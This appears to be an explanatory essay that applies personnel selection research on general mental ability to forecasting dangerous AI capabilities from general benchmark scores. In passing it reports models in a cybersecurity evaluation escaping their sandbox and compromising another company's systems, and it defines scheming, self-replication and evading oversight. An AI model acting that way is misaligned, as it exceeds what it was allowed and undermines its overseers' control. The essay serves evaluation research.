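# What personnel selection research implies for predicting dangerous AI capabilities from general scores

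## What does it mean to predict a specific ability from a general score?

Personnel selection research is the branch of psychology that studies how well tests, interviews and other assessments predict people's later performance at work. Much of it concerns general mental ability, which is what tests of different cognitive skills measure in common, and how well one measure of it predicts success in jobs as different as nursing and welding. AI evaluators now face a similar question. They give each new model many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers), and several groups combine the results into one general score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. Evaluators want to know whether such a score can predict a model's ability to attack computer systems, help someone make a pathogen or run copies of itself without human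 help.

They can also test for these abilities directly, but such tests are slow, expensive and incomplete. Researchers needed a laboratory trial with 153 participants to find out whether AI models of mid-2025 helped people complete a multistage biological procedure, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank. The guide also says that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. Tests can also be unsafe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

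Outside evaluators also depend on what a developer lets them see and publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had special access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Tests become too easy as models improve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its first estimates of how long a job a model can finish mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an international conference, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) concluded that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and they asked for efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed ones.

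General scores take little extra work to obtain, because developers and others run the benchmarks anyway. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) counted scores for 548 model configurations on a single public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Some people already use such scores to look for signs of danger. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report general scores, including the ECI, as relevant to the risk of misbehaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which recommends public benchmarks in its discussion of early warning signs for hazardous capabilities.

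Benchmarks contain little direct evidence about dangerous abilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions in which none covered self-replication, evading human oversight or autonomous AI development. Forecasting those abilities from benchmark scores therefore has to rely on a statistical tendency for models that do well on the ordinary questions to do well at the dangerous task too.

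### Correlation and the error that remains

The usual measure of such a regularity is the correlation coefficient, r. It is the average, across cases, of the product of each case's standard scores on the two quantities. A standard score is the case's value minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the cases spread around the average. A score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above average. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation.

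If a case stands x standard deviations above average on the predictor, the best straight-line forecast puts it r times x standard deviations above average on the outcome. The square of the correlation, r², is the share of the variance in the outcome that these forecasts account for, or "variance explained". The rest is error. Measured in standard deviations of the outcome, its typical size is

√(1 − r²)

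Someone who has no predictor and forecasts the average every time has an error of 1. For each of three correlations, the table gives the forecast for a model two standard deviations above average on a general score. The ranges assume that errors are normally distributed and have the same spread at every score.

| r | Variance explained | Remaining error | Forecast, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
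| .22 | 5% | .98 | 0.4 (−1.5 to 2.4) |
| .50 | 25% | .87 | 1.0 (−0.7 to 2.7) |
| .90 | 81% | .44 | 1.8 (0.9 to 2.7) |

A correlation of .50 reduces prediction error by only 13%. Halving the error requires a correlation of about .87.

How strong the correlation r between a general score and a specific ability needs to be depends on the use. An employer who fills hundreds of posts gains even from a weak predictor, because recruits who score one standard deviation above the average applicant will perform r standard deviations better on average, and errors about individuals average out. An evaluator usually wants to know about one particular model. Suppose that a skill becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above the average model, a level that about 2% of models exceed. A model two standard deviations above average on the general score has about a 5% chance of exceeding that level if r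 is .22, 12% if r is .50 and 32% if r is .90. Even at .90 the chance is below half, because the model's predicted skill is 1.8 standard deviations above average, which is less than two.

### A hiring example

Suppose a company hires 200 technicians to maintain its computer network and gives them all tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the company combines the results into one estimate of general mental ability. A year later, supervisors rate each technician's work. The rating is the *criterion*, the outcome that the tests are meant to predict, and the correlation between the ability estimate and the rating is the *validity coefficient*. Suppose it is .50, which is close to the .51 that *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) estimated for general mental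 ability. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes) defends that figure against later, lower estimates.

The company now considers a second test, in which candidates look for faults in a practice network. Its results correlate .40 with the ratings. Whether it is worth the money depends on its *incremental validity*, the improvement in prediction from adding it to the first test, and this in turn depends on how far the two tests overlap. With r₁ and r₂ for the two validity coefficients and r₁₂ for the correlation between the tests, the best weighted combination has a squared correlation with the criterion of

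R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

If the tests correlate .60 with each other, their combined validity is .52, hardly better than the .50 from general mental ability alone. If they correlate only .10, the combined validity is .61. On its own, the fault-finding test predicts equally well in both cases. Schmidt and Hunter based their summary of 85 years of research on this kind of comparison, pairing general mental ability with each of 18 other selection procedures.

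Researchers have begun to judge AI tests in the same way. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) examines what creativity tests predict beyond general capability. Scores from a broad knowledge benchmark correlate .87 with one measure of creative output. Even a flawless creativity test could correlate at most about .49 with the part of that measure the benchmark does not predict. This limit equals the prediction error, √(1 − .87²).

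A validity coefficient applies to a particular use of a test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI tools for recruitment, describes validation as an argument that connects the job, the measure, the criterion and the decision. The company's test may work well for hiring technicians but poorly for choosing which of them to promote to manager.

### What evaluators want to forecast

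For AI models, the criterion is a *dangerous capability*, an ability that could enable severe harm. *FUSE* (2026), an evaluation framework, counts a model's ability to move an adversary along the steps from access to a harmful outcome, but does not cover models that act on their own over long periods. The CSIS guide calls a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Under this definition, danger depends on who is using the model and what they already have, since a laboratory with trained staff and materials can do more with the same advice than a novice can. A score for the model alone therefore could not establish how dangerous it is. The guide concludes that models do not become more dangerous evenly across fields as they become more intelligent.

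*Autonomous replication* means that an AI system obtains resources, such as money or computing power, and runs copies of itself without human help. Song and colleagues list earning or seizing resources among the abilities that could undermine human control, along with evading oversight, persuasion and cyber attack.

These are all abilities, whereas a *propensity* is what a model tends to do. *Scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that developers or users did not intend while appearing to comply, requires both the ability to plan and hide the plan and an inclination to use that ability. A general score might forecast the ability well but the inclination badly. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that general capability is largely decoupled from models' propensity for unsafe behaviour. Employers likewise don't expect a reasoning test to identify people who will embezzle.

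### The analogy and its weak points

| Personnel selection | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Workers and applicants | AI models |
| Cognitive tests | Benchmarks |
| General mental ability | A general score, such as the ECI |
| Job performance | Success at a dangerous task |

The rows match in form, and the formulas above apply to both columns, but the models in the right-hand column are a much worse sample. There are few of them, and Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that they are not independent draws from a population, since each improves on its predecessors and most learn from overlapping internet text. Of the 548 configurations on Zhu's leaderboard, only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, and one model can appear several times under different settings.

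Developers also train their models to do well on the tests, a feedback loop that Krakauer finds absent from human testing. Applicants may practise for an aptitude test, but developers can redesign a model between tests.

The criterion is often itself a test. In one study that CSIS describes, nonexperts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The 153-person laboratory trial found no significant effect on completing the work. A general score that predicted the first result perfectly could still fail to predict the second. A strong correlation between two tests can also mislead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. When a supposed test of danger largely measures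 general skill, a general score will predict it well, but that correlation is not evidence about danger.

### The case for psychometric evaluation of AI

Researchers have for some years urged AI evaluators to adopt methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. In an early paper, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), Wang, Jiang and colleagues argued that scores on a fixed list of tasks are a poor guide to a general-purpose system, because users can set it tasks that no tester foresaw. They said evaluators should instead measure constructs, the underlying traits that explain performance across many tasks, and use those to predict performance on new tasks. They also warned against simply giving models tests made for people. For example, reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a language model's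 answers. Speed, which often accompanies high ability in people, is also a poor sign of ability in AI models, because small models run faster than large ones without being more able. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) extended the programme to safety and called for methods that predict dangerous behaviour as well as task performance.

Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ask whether excellent marks in the licensing examination are enough for a medical practice to hire "Dr. A.I." as a junior doctor. They note that GPT-4 passed Japanese medical licensing examinations, but that language models sometimes chose answers a doctor must never choose. An aggregate mark hides such errors and is little help in predicting how the system will handle a single patient.

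The most developed version of the idea so far is *ADeLe*, a method from Microsoft and university researchers that rates each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of 18 abilities, such as attention and reasoning. A model's score on an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Comparing the model's profile with a new task's demands predicted success or failure with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This accuracy is a different measure from a validity coefficient. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks, always predicting success is right 80% of the time, so the 88% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models succeeded.

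Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, come closest to treating a model as a job applicant. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires. They measured basic abilities because employers can assume that adult applicants share a foundation of perception, reasoning and communication, but cannot safely assume this of AI. This is another weak point in the analogy. Their method weights abilities by importance and does not test whether a system reaches a required level. That suits a company looking for promising uses, but assessing a dangerous capability depends on knowing whether the system reaches that level.

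There is also a statistical objection. Classical test theory assumes that an observed score is a true score plus random error, which averages out over many questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems violate this assumption because wording, settings and context shift their results in consistent directions. Adding more questions of the same kind would not remove this error.

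Most of these researchers want a profile of several abilities instead of one aggregate score. Schmidt and Hunter instead started with one general measure and asked what else improved prediction when added to it. Zhu studied the same question for AI benchmarks and found that, under the best-fitting methods, several statistical factors predicted held-out scores modestly better than a single index. However, the outcomes Zhu predicted were scores on other benchmarks, not an external criterion such as a successful attack.

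No published work appears to have applied the findings of personnel selection research directly to dangerous capabilities. The closest is Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which draws on personnel security, the practice of reducing the risk from trusted staff who turn harmful. Martin and Mercer treat competence as one of four parts of trustworthiness, alongside benign intentions, integrity and consistency, so their subject is mainly inclination rather than ability. They also concede that many personnel security practices have limited evidence behind them. Selection research has far more data, but the data are about people. Applying its lessons to AI models therefore means drawing inferences from two separate literatures, and each lesson needs to be checked against results from models.

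## How well does general mental ability predict job performance?

Researchers estimate a test's validity coefficient with one of two designs. In a *predictive* study, applicants take the test, the employer hires some of them, and researchers later collect supervisors' ratings. In a *concurrent* study, people who already hold the job take the test, and supervisors rate them at about the same time. *Revisiting the design of selection systems* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 80% of the studies that reviewers have pooled are concurrent.

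Either design produces one correlation for one group of workers, and the groups are often small. Schmidt and Hunter give 40 to 70 employees as the usual size in the older studies. In a sample that small, chance alone can move the correlation a long way. The typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is approximately

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

where n is the number of workers. If the true correlation is .25 and n is 50, the standard error is .13, and 95% of studies will report a figure between about 0 and .51. Psychologists long took such differences to be real. They believed that a test could work in one company and fail in another because of subtle differences between jobs that no analyst could detect, a theory known as *situational specificity*. In the late 1970s Schmidt and Hunter showed that most of the variation came from small samples and other defects in the studies.

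They and others then developed *meta-analysis*, a set of methods for combining many studies. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, describes four steps: define the question, find the studies, correct their correlations for known defects, and summarise the corrected values. Analysts usually give larger samples more weight in the average. They also compare the spread of the results with the spread that chance and other defects alone would produce. The remaining spread is the *residual standard deviation*, an estimate of how much validity really differs between settings.

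### From .51 to .22

Schmidt and Hunter's figure of .51 for general mental ability comes from one meta-analysis, which Hunter carried out for the US Department of Labor and which covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The workers had all taken the General Aptitude Test Battery, which state employment offices used to advise unemployed people and refer them to employers. Its twelve tests range from vocabulary and arithmetic to finger dexterity, and Hunter built his measure of general ability from the verbal, numerical and spatial ones.

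The .51 applies only to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual work and mid-level office work, which made up 62% of jobs in the US economy. In *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) went back to the technical reports on the same battery and report that Hunter's average across all jobs was .45. Sackett and colleagues point out that every study behind the .51 was at least 50 years old by the time of their review. They had already lowered the estimate to .31 because they considered Hunter's correction for range restriction far too large.

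*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a newer meta-analysis co-written by Sackett, uses only studies from this century. It covers 153 samples and 40,740 people. The mean observed correlation between general ability and overall job performance is .16, with a residual standard deviation of .09. Correcting all the studies for errors in measuring performance, and only the predictive studies for range restriction, raises the mean to .22 and the residual standard deviation to .11.

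An early version of this work suggested that jobs had changed. Manufacturing dominated the old data, and supervisors there could rate the quantity and quality of a worker's output. More people now work in teams, so supervisors also rate cooperation and helpfulness, which general ability predicts less well. Cucina and Hayes find this hard to believe, because jobs have also become more complex and ability has traditionally predicted performance better in complex jobs. In *A reply to commentaries* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer that both changes can happen together, because ability may predict a smaller part of a job that has come to include other things. This is still a hypothesis. The old and new samples differ in many ways, so comparing their averages cannot show which difference matters.

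Two other critics, Ones and Viswesvaran, suspected bias in the new studies. Researchers often include an ability test to show that a new test improves on it, and such studies might make general ability look weak. Sackett and colleagues checked this by comparing studies that found an improvement, studies that looked for one but did not find it, and studies that did not look for one. The validity of ability tests did not differ between the three groups, though they called this check preliminary.

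### How much validity varies between settings

The residual standard deviation of .11 is half the size of the mean. Meta-analysts usually convert it into an 80% credibility interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of settings. If validities follow a normal distribution, the interval is

.22 ± 1.28 × .11, or about .08 to .36

In one setting out of ten, general ability would predict performance with a validity below .08, which is almost useless. In another one out of ten, validity would exceed .36, and in fewer than one in 200 it would reach .51. The interval from .08 to .36 describes variation across settings. The uncertainty about the mean is much smaller because there are 153 samples.

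Schmidt and Hunter concluded that real variation between settings was usually small and might be zero. They were right that chance explains most of the scatter in raw results. For supervisors' ratings in medium-complexity jobs, Salgado and Moscoso found that sampling error and other statistical defects explained 77% of the variance across 214 samples. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about .09 around a corrected mean correlation of .44. The spread in the newer data is much larger relative to the mean.

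Some of this variation may still come from the studies themselves. Sackett and colleagues list several possible causes, including differences between jobs, differences in test quality and the mixture of predictive and concurrent designs. Another possible cause is the way performance is measured. One company's rating of "overall performance" may cover only the worker's own tasks, while another's includes helping colleagues and following rules, and published studies often do not record what the rating covers. An employer therefore cannot tell from the meta-analysis where in the interval its own case lies. Sackett and colleagues recommend using meta-analytic results to identify promising predictors, not to estimate how well a predictor will work in a particular setting.

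They also suggest that a cautious employer should look at the low end of each method's validity interval as well as the mean. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, have a mean validity of .42, but the low end of their interval is .18. Scored questionnaires about applicants' past experience have a lower mean, .38, but a higher low end, .26. An employer who cares more about avoiding a useless test than finding a very good one might choose the questionnaire.

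### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Most validity studies use supervisors' ratings as the criterion, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Suppose each rating is the worker's real performance plus a random error. The *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real performance. Random errors have no relation to test scores, so they do not add to the covariance between the test and the ratings. They do make the ratings more spread out, and this lowers the correlation. To estimate the correlation with real performance, researchers divide by the square root of the reliability:

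corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the criterion)

With an observed mean of .16 and a reliability of .52, the corrected correlation is .16 / √.52 = .22. The correction is larger when the criterion is less reliable, so a conservative researcher would use the higher of two plausible reliabilities.

The figure of .52, from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), is the average correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker's overall performance. Some researchers thought it too low, and Shen et al. (2014) defended it as an empirical estimate that new data could overturn. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pools 132 samples and finds an average of .65. It advises against using any overall average, because the reliability is .57 for managers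 and .68 for other workers. Reliability also varies with the purpose of the rating. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) estimated it at .61 for supervisors' ratings given for research and .45 for those given for administrative use.

| Basis of the estimate | Reliability | An observed .16 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings for administrative use | .45 | .24 |
| The 1996 meta-analysis | .52 | .22 |
| Hunter's assumption | .60 | .21 |
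| The 2024 meta-analysis | .65 | .20 |
| Research ratings in the aptitude battery's reports | .70 | .19 |

The choice among these reliability estimates changes the corrected correlation by at most .05. This correction alone would raise the correlation from .16 to .51 only if the reliability were about .10, which nobody proposes.

Murphy and DeShon raise a deeper objection in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*. They argue that disagreement between supervisors is partly systematic. For example, one supervisor may see how a nurse treats patients while another sees mostly the paperwork. Both can be right, so the formula should not treat their disagreement as random error. Murphy and DeShon recommend generalizability theory, which divides the variation in ratings among several sources. Schmidt et al. (2000) reply in *Reliability is not validity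 and validity is not reliability* that the correlation between raters does indicate reliability. They say Murphy and DeShon's argument leads to the radical conclusion that the traditional measurement models cannot be used with job ratings at all. The two sides disagree about what "real performance" means, so more data on how often supervisors agree would not settle the dispute.

### Ratings and hands-on tests

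Researchers can also measure performance without asking a supervisor. In a hands-on test, workers carry out part of the job, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer records on a checklist which steps they do correctly. Cucina and Hayes used data that Hunter had gathered separately from the aptitude battery to compare the two criteria:

- with hands-on tests, the validity of general mental ability was .49 (11 studies, 3,281 people);
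- with supervisors' ratings, it was .27 (12 studies, 3,605 people).

Both figures are corrected for unreliability in the criterion but not for range restriction, so the dispute about range restriction does not explain the gap between them. The higher figure corresponds to 24% of variance explained and the lower to 7%.

Performance ratings seem to measure something rather different from task performance. Cucina and Hayes cite an analysis of six studies in which supervisors' ratings correlated only .20 with scores on simulations of the work, or .35 after corrections. A test can therefore predict one well and the other badly. In Project A, a large US Army research programme, general ability had a validity of .15 for a factor summarising supervisors' and peers' ratings and .65 for general soldiering proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. However, the proficiency measure included tests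 of job knowledge as well as hands-on tasks, and a test of general ability should predict scores on other tests well.

Cucina and Hayes report that among 14,892 people in one dataset, reasoning ability predicted how accurately they could shoot a handgun at a stationary target, with a validity of .27. That is higher than the recent estimates for overall job performance, even though shooting is largely a physical skill. They consider this a paradox for anyone who judges performance only by supervisors' ratings.

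Sackett and colleagues accept much of this. They say that their conclusions concern only supervisors' ratings of overall performance and that ability probably predicts technical tasks better. But they argue that hands-on tests measure maximum performance, because a soldier who repairs a radio for a few minutes under observation will usually try hard. Supervisors see what the soldier does over months, when effort also counts. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the distinction is so clear, because participants often know that their results are only for research and may not try their hardest. They also note that personality traits, which should matter mostly through effort, predicted the Army's proficiency measures (.25 and .26) better than its ratings (.18). This second argument is weak because the proficiency measures included some ratings by supervisors and peers.

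The table uses Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis to compare five criteria for the same test battery in medium-complexity jobs. The fourth column applies the formula above to the raw correlations, using Salgado and Moscoso's reliability figures. The last column gives their full estimates, which also correct for range restriction.

| Criterion | People | Raw r | Corrected for reliability only | Fully corrected |
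|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work samples | 562 | .31 | .34 | .55 |
| Production records | 357 | .21 | .24 | .37 |
| Supervisors' ratings | 17,977 | .27 | .32 | .44 |
| Instructors' ratings in training | 3,336 | .34 | .40 | .53 |
| Grades | 2,235 | .39 | .43 | .64 |

The correlation is again higher for hands-on tests than for ratings, but only by .02 before the correction for range restriction, compared with .22 in the data that Cucina and Hayes used. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its size.

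General ability predicted production records, an objective measure of work, less well than it predicted supervisors' ratings, which also complicates the case against ratings. Salgado and Moscoso suggest that ability may predict what people can do at their best better than what they usually do. That would fit this result, since output over several weeks depends on effort. The estimate for production records is imprecise, though, because it is based on 357 people.

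### Training and job complexity

General ability predicts success in training better than it predicts ratings on the job. Schmidt and Hunter estimate the validity for training at .56. Cucina and Hayes cite supporting military data, with validities of .55 across ten US Navy schools with 26,097 trainees and .44 for final grades in a set of 224,048 cases. Sackett and colleagues agree that ability is the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training. They add that nobody had yet revised the training estimates to address the dispute about range restriction, so the .56 may also be too high.

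The complexity of the job makes a difference as well. Hunter's estimates for job performance were:

| Type of job | Validity |
|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | .58 |
| Complex technical | .56 |
| Medium complexity | .51 |
| Semi-skilled | .40 |
| Unskilled | .23 |

A likely reason that general ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs is that it helps people learn a job, and complex jobs require more learning. Hunter found that general ability predicted success in training almost equally well at every level of job complexity.

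Salgado and Moscoso found that validity rose less steeply with job complexity when performance was measured by supervisors' ratings. The corrected validities were .34 for low-complexity jobs, .44 for medium and .50 for high. The raw correlations were .20, .27 and .28, so the difference between medium and high complexity comes almost entirely from the corrections. The evidence that ability predicts performance less well in simple jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it predicts performance best in the most complex ones.

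### The lesson for AI evaluators

How well the ECI predicts hacking ability may likewise depend on whether "hacking ability" means solving a set exercise, breaking into a realistic network or helping a novice to do so. For workers, in one body of data, the validity of general ability was .27 or .49, depending on the criterion. The gap may be a different size for AI, because part of it comes from supervisors' opinions. No such opinions are involved when a computer checks whether an attack succeeded. But when experts grade a model's plan for an attack, their disagreements weaken the correlation as supervisors' disagreements do.

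The correction for unreliability also applies to tests of AI models. Suppose a general score correlates .60 with success on ten hacking tasks, and results on two such sets of ten correlate .70 with each other. The estimated correlation with the underlying skill is .60 / √.70, or .72. An evaluator should use .72 to judge how well the score predicts the skill, and .60 to forecast the result of the next ten-task test. However, the correction assumes that errors are random. Jo and Wilson object that wording and settings shift AI results in consistent directions, which is much like Murphy and DeShon's objection about supervisors.

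A general score should predict an outcome best when both depend on the same skills. Hough and Oswald (2023) argue in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that structured interviews work well mainly when they test the abilities that the performance measure also covers. By the same reasoning, an index made up largely of coding benchmarks would probably predict a model's ability to write attack software better than its ability to give useful advice in a biology laboratory.

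The validity of a general score depends as much on the population as on the criterion. Employers relied for decades on a validity estimate from workers tested before 1972, and studies of more recent workers found less than half that value. AI models change far faster than workforces do, and evaluators lack the equivalent of 153 separate samples for estimating how much validity varies. An evaluator can therefore report a general score's validity only for a stated criterion, such as completing a network attack without help, and a stated population, such as the models released in a given year.

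## How does range restriction change a correlation, and when should it be corrected?

An employer wants to know how well a test predicts applicants' performance, but researchers can measure performance only among the people hired. These people usually differ less in ability than the full group of applicants. This narrowing, called *range restriction*, usually lowers the correlation between test scores and performance. Researchers disagree about how much to correct for it, and this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between the older validity estimate for general mental ability (.51) and the revised one (.31).

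### Why selecting high scorers lowers a correlation

Suppose a company hires all 1,000 of its applicants and a year later plots each person as a dot, with test scores on the horizontal axis and job performance on the vertical axis. If the correlation is .50, the dots form a broad cloud that tilts upwards to the right. If we cover the left half of the chart, only people with above-average scores remain. The cloud is now much narrower but almost as tall, so its tilt is harder to see. An extra point on the test still goes with as much extra performance as before. But the remaining people differ less in their scores, so a larger share of the differences in their performance comes from other things, such as effort and experience.

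If scores follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is 1 among all applicants and .60 among the top half, and the correlation falls from .50 to .33. Among the top tenth, the standard deviation is .41 and the correlation is .23. A researcher who saw only these workers might conclude that the test was poor, although it had helped the company choose them.

### The standard correction

The usual correction uses r, the correlation among the workers, and U, the applicants' standard deviation on the test divided by the workers'. Some researchers report the inverse, u = 1/U, which is the share of the applicants' spread that remains among the workers.

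Set the variance of the workers' performance at 1. Differences in test scores account for r² of it, and everything else accounts for 1 − r². Among the applicants, the part that goes with the test is U² times as large, while the rest stays the same. The applicants' performance therefore has a variance of U²r² + 1 − r², which equals 1 + r²(U² − 1), and the correlation among them is

R = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

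For r = .30 and U = 1.5, the numerator is .45 and the denominator is √1.1125, or about 1.055. The corrected correlation is about .43, and the variance explained rises from 9% to 18%.

This derivation assumes that the relation between test score and performance is a straight line, so that the slope among the workers also holds for the people the company rejected. It also assumes that the scatter around that line is the same at every score. If ability matters a lot at low levels but little above some threshold, the line among high-scoring workers is too flat and the correction is too small. If performance varies more among low scorers than among high scorers, the correction is too large. Researchers can rarely check either assumption, because the rejected applicants never did the job.

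The correction also magnifies chance errors. In a study of 50 workers with a correlation of .30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .05 to .55. After a correction with U = 1.5, it runs from about .07 to .71.

### Direct and indirect selection

The formula fits *direct* selection, in which a company ranks applicants by their test scores and hires from the top down. Selection is *indirect* when the company hires on another basis that correlates with the test, such as an interview. The two main study designs differ in this respect, because the company may have used the test scores to choose among applicants in a predictive study but almost certainly didn't in a concurrent one.

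Indirect selection narrows the spread of test scores much less. Call the test x and the actual basis of hiring z. The share of the variance in x that z can predict is r_zx², the square of the correlation between them. Selection on z shrinks this share by a factor of u_z² and leaves the rest unchanged, so that

u_x² = 1 − r_zx²(1 − u_z²)

Suppose that interview scores correlate .5 with test scores and the company hires the half of applicants who score highest in the interview, which makes u_z about .6. Then u_x² is 1 − .25 × .64, or .84, and u_x is about .92. Selection has reduced the spread of interview scores by about 40% but the spread of test scores by only about 8%.

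Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculated the remaining spread for many such combinations in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The table gives some of their results, scaled so that the applicants' standard deviation on the test is 1.

| Basis of hiring | Half hired | 30% hired | 10% hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test itself | .60 | .52 | .41 |
| Another variable that correlates .9 with the test | .69 | .63 | .56 |
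| Another variable that correlates .7 | .83 | .80 | .76 |
| Another variable that correlates .5 | .92 | .90 | .89 |
| Another variable that correlates .3 | .97 | .97 | .96 |

Under indirect selection, the spread depends more on the correlation than on the share of applicants hired. At a correlation of .5, hiring only one applicant in 100 would still leave a spread of .88.

A test score reflects both ability and chance, such as lucky guesses. A company that hires on interviews narrows the spread of ability among its employees but not the spread of chance errors on a test they take later, so the spread of test scores shrinks less than the spread of ability. If the test's reliability among applicants is .80, a u of .67 for test scores corresponds to about .56 for ability.

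In 2006 Hunter, Schmidt and Le showed that the direct formula corrects too little when selection is indirect, which they said is the case in most data. They estimated that earlier meta-analyses had underestimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%. Sackett and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. The table above assumes a test without errors, so indirect selection should narrow real test scores even less than the table shows, which makes a very low u hard to explain. Both points are correct, because a given u implies a larger correction under indirect selection, but a low u is also less likely to occur.

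### How meta-analysts estimated the spread among applicants

Most published studies report the workers' standard deviation but not the applicants'. Meta-analysts therefore estimated a typical U from another source and used it to correct the average correlation across all their studies. Sackett and colleagues examined five ways of doing this and found serious problems with each. They acknowledged having used these methods in their own research and taught them to students.

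- **Studies that report both standard deviations.** Such studies are nearly always predictive. In a European meta-analysis of 120 studies of ability tests, Salgado and colleagues (2003) had estimates of U for 20, with a mean of 1.61. They applied this mean to the whole set, which together with the correction for unreliable ratings raised the average validity from .29 to .62. Yet 78% of the studies had tested current employees.
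- **Hiring rates.** A company that hires half its applicants on the test alone produces a U of 1.67, but few companies rely on one test. At 174 colleges and universities, an average offer rate of 62% would have implied a U of 1.54 for the SAT admission test. The real figure was 1.2.
- **Workers pooled across many jobs.** Hunter used this method for the estimate of .51.
- **Test publishers' norms.** These describe a broad group of people who took the test, and this group may vary more than the applicants for a particular job.
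- **Assumed values.** Dye and colleagues (1993) borrowed figures for job knowledge tests from a paper that had used them only to illustrate the calculation. In a study of interviews, Huffcutt and colleagues (2014) assumed that companies in the concurrent studies had hired 5% of candidates, although the U in their predictive studies implied about 50%.

The most common error was to apply a U from predictive studies to concurrent ones. Suppose that a test's validity among applicants is .30 everywhere, and a meta-analyst has 20 predictive studies with a u of .60 and 80 concurrent studies with a u of .95, all of the same size. If the direct formula holds for both groups, the observed correlations are .19 and .29, and their average is .27. Correcting this average with the U of 1.67 from the predictive studies gives .42, which is .12 too high, while the uncorrected average is only .03 too low.

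Sackett and colleagues recommend dividing the studies by design, correcting the predictive ones and then combining the two averages. Their principle of conservative estimation is that meta-analysts who cannot separate the designs and have no sound estimate of U should make no correction and say that the result may be an underestimate. Sackett and colleagues don't dispute the formulas themselves.

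### Why the estimate fell from .51 to .31

Hunter had no applicant data for the General Aptitude Test Battery studies, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs and treated their standard deviation as the applicants'. It was about 50% larger than the typical standard deviation within one job, which made his u .67. The pooled group varied more because average ability differs from job to job, and a u of .67 means those differences made up about 55% of its variance.

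The companies in these studies had not used the battery to choose workers, so any selection on it was indirect. The table above shows that, at ordinary hiring rates, a u of .67 would require a correlation of nearly .9 between the battery and the real basis of hiring. Sackett and colleagues searched for correlations between ability tests and other selection methods and found none much above .50: .30 for structured interviews, .48 for job knowledge tests and .50 for questionnaires about past experience. They also had data from 264 later studies of the same battery, which gave a u of .94.

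They therefore dropped Hunter's correction, so their estimate of .31 is corrected for unreliable ratings but not for range restriction. The same review lowered the estimates for most other selection methods by .10 to .20. In a 2023 follow-up, Sackett and colleagues report that many practitioners were relieved, because their own studies had never produced the old, high figures. This is weak support for the lower estimates, since an uncorrected local study would give a low figure whether or not range restriction was severe.

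Range restriction does not explain the whole fall from .51 to .31. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, rightly objects that the .51 applies to jobs of medium complexity, while the .31 mixes jobs of all kinds. Hunter's average across all jobs was .45, and restoring his correction for range restriction raises .31 to .44. So the correction explains about two-thirds of the fall, and the mix of jobs explains most of the rest.

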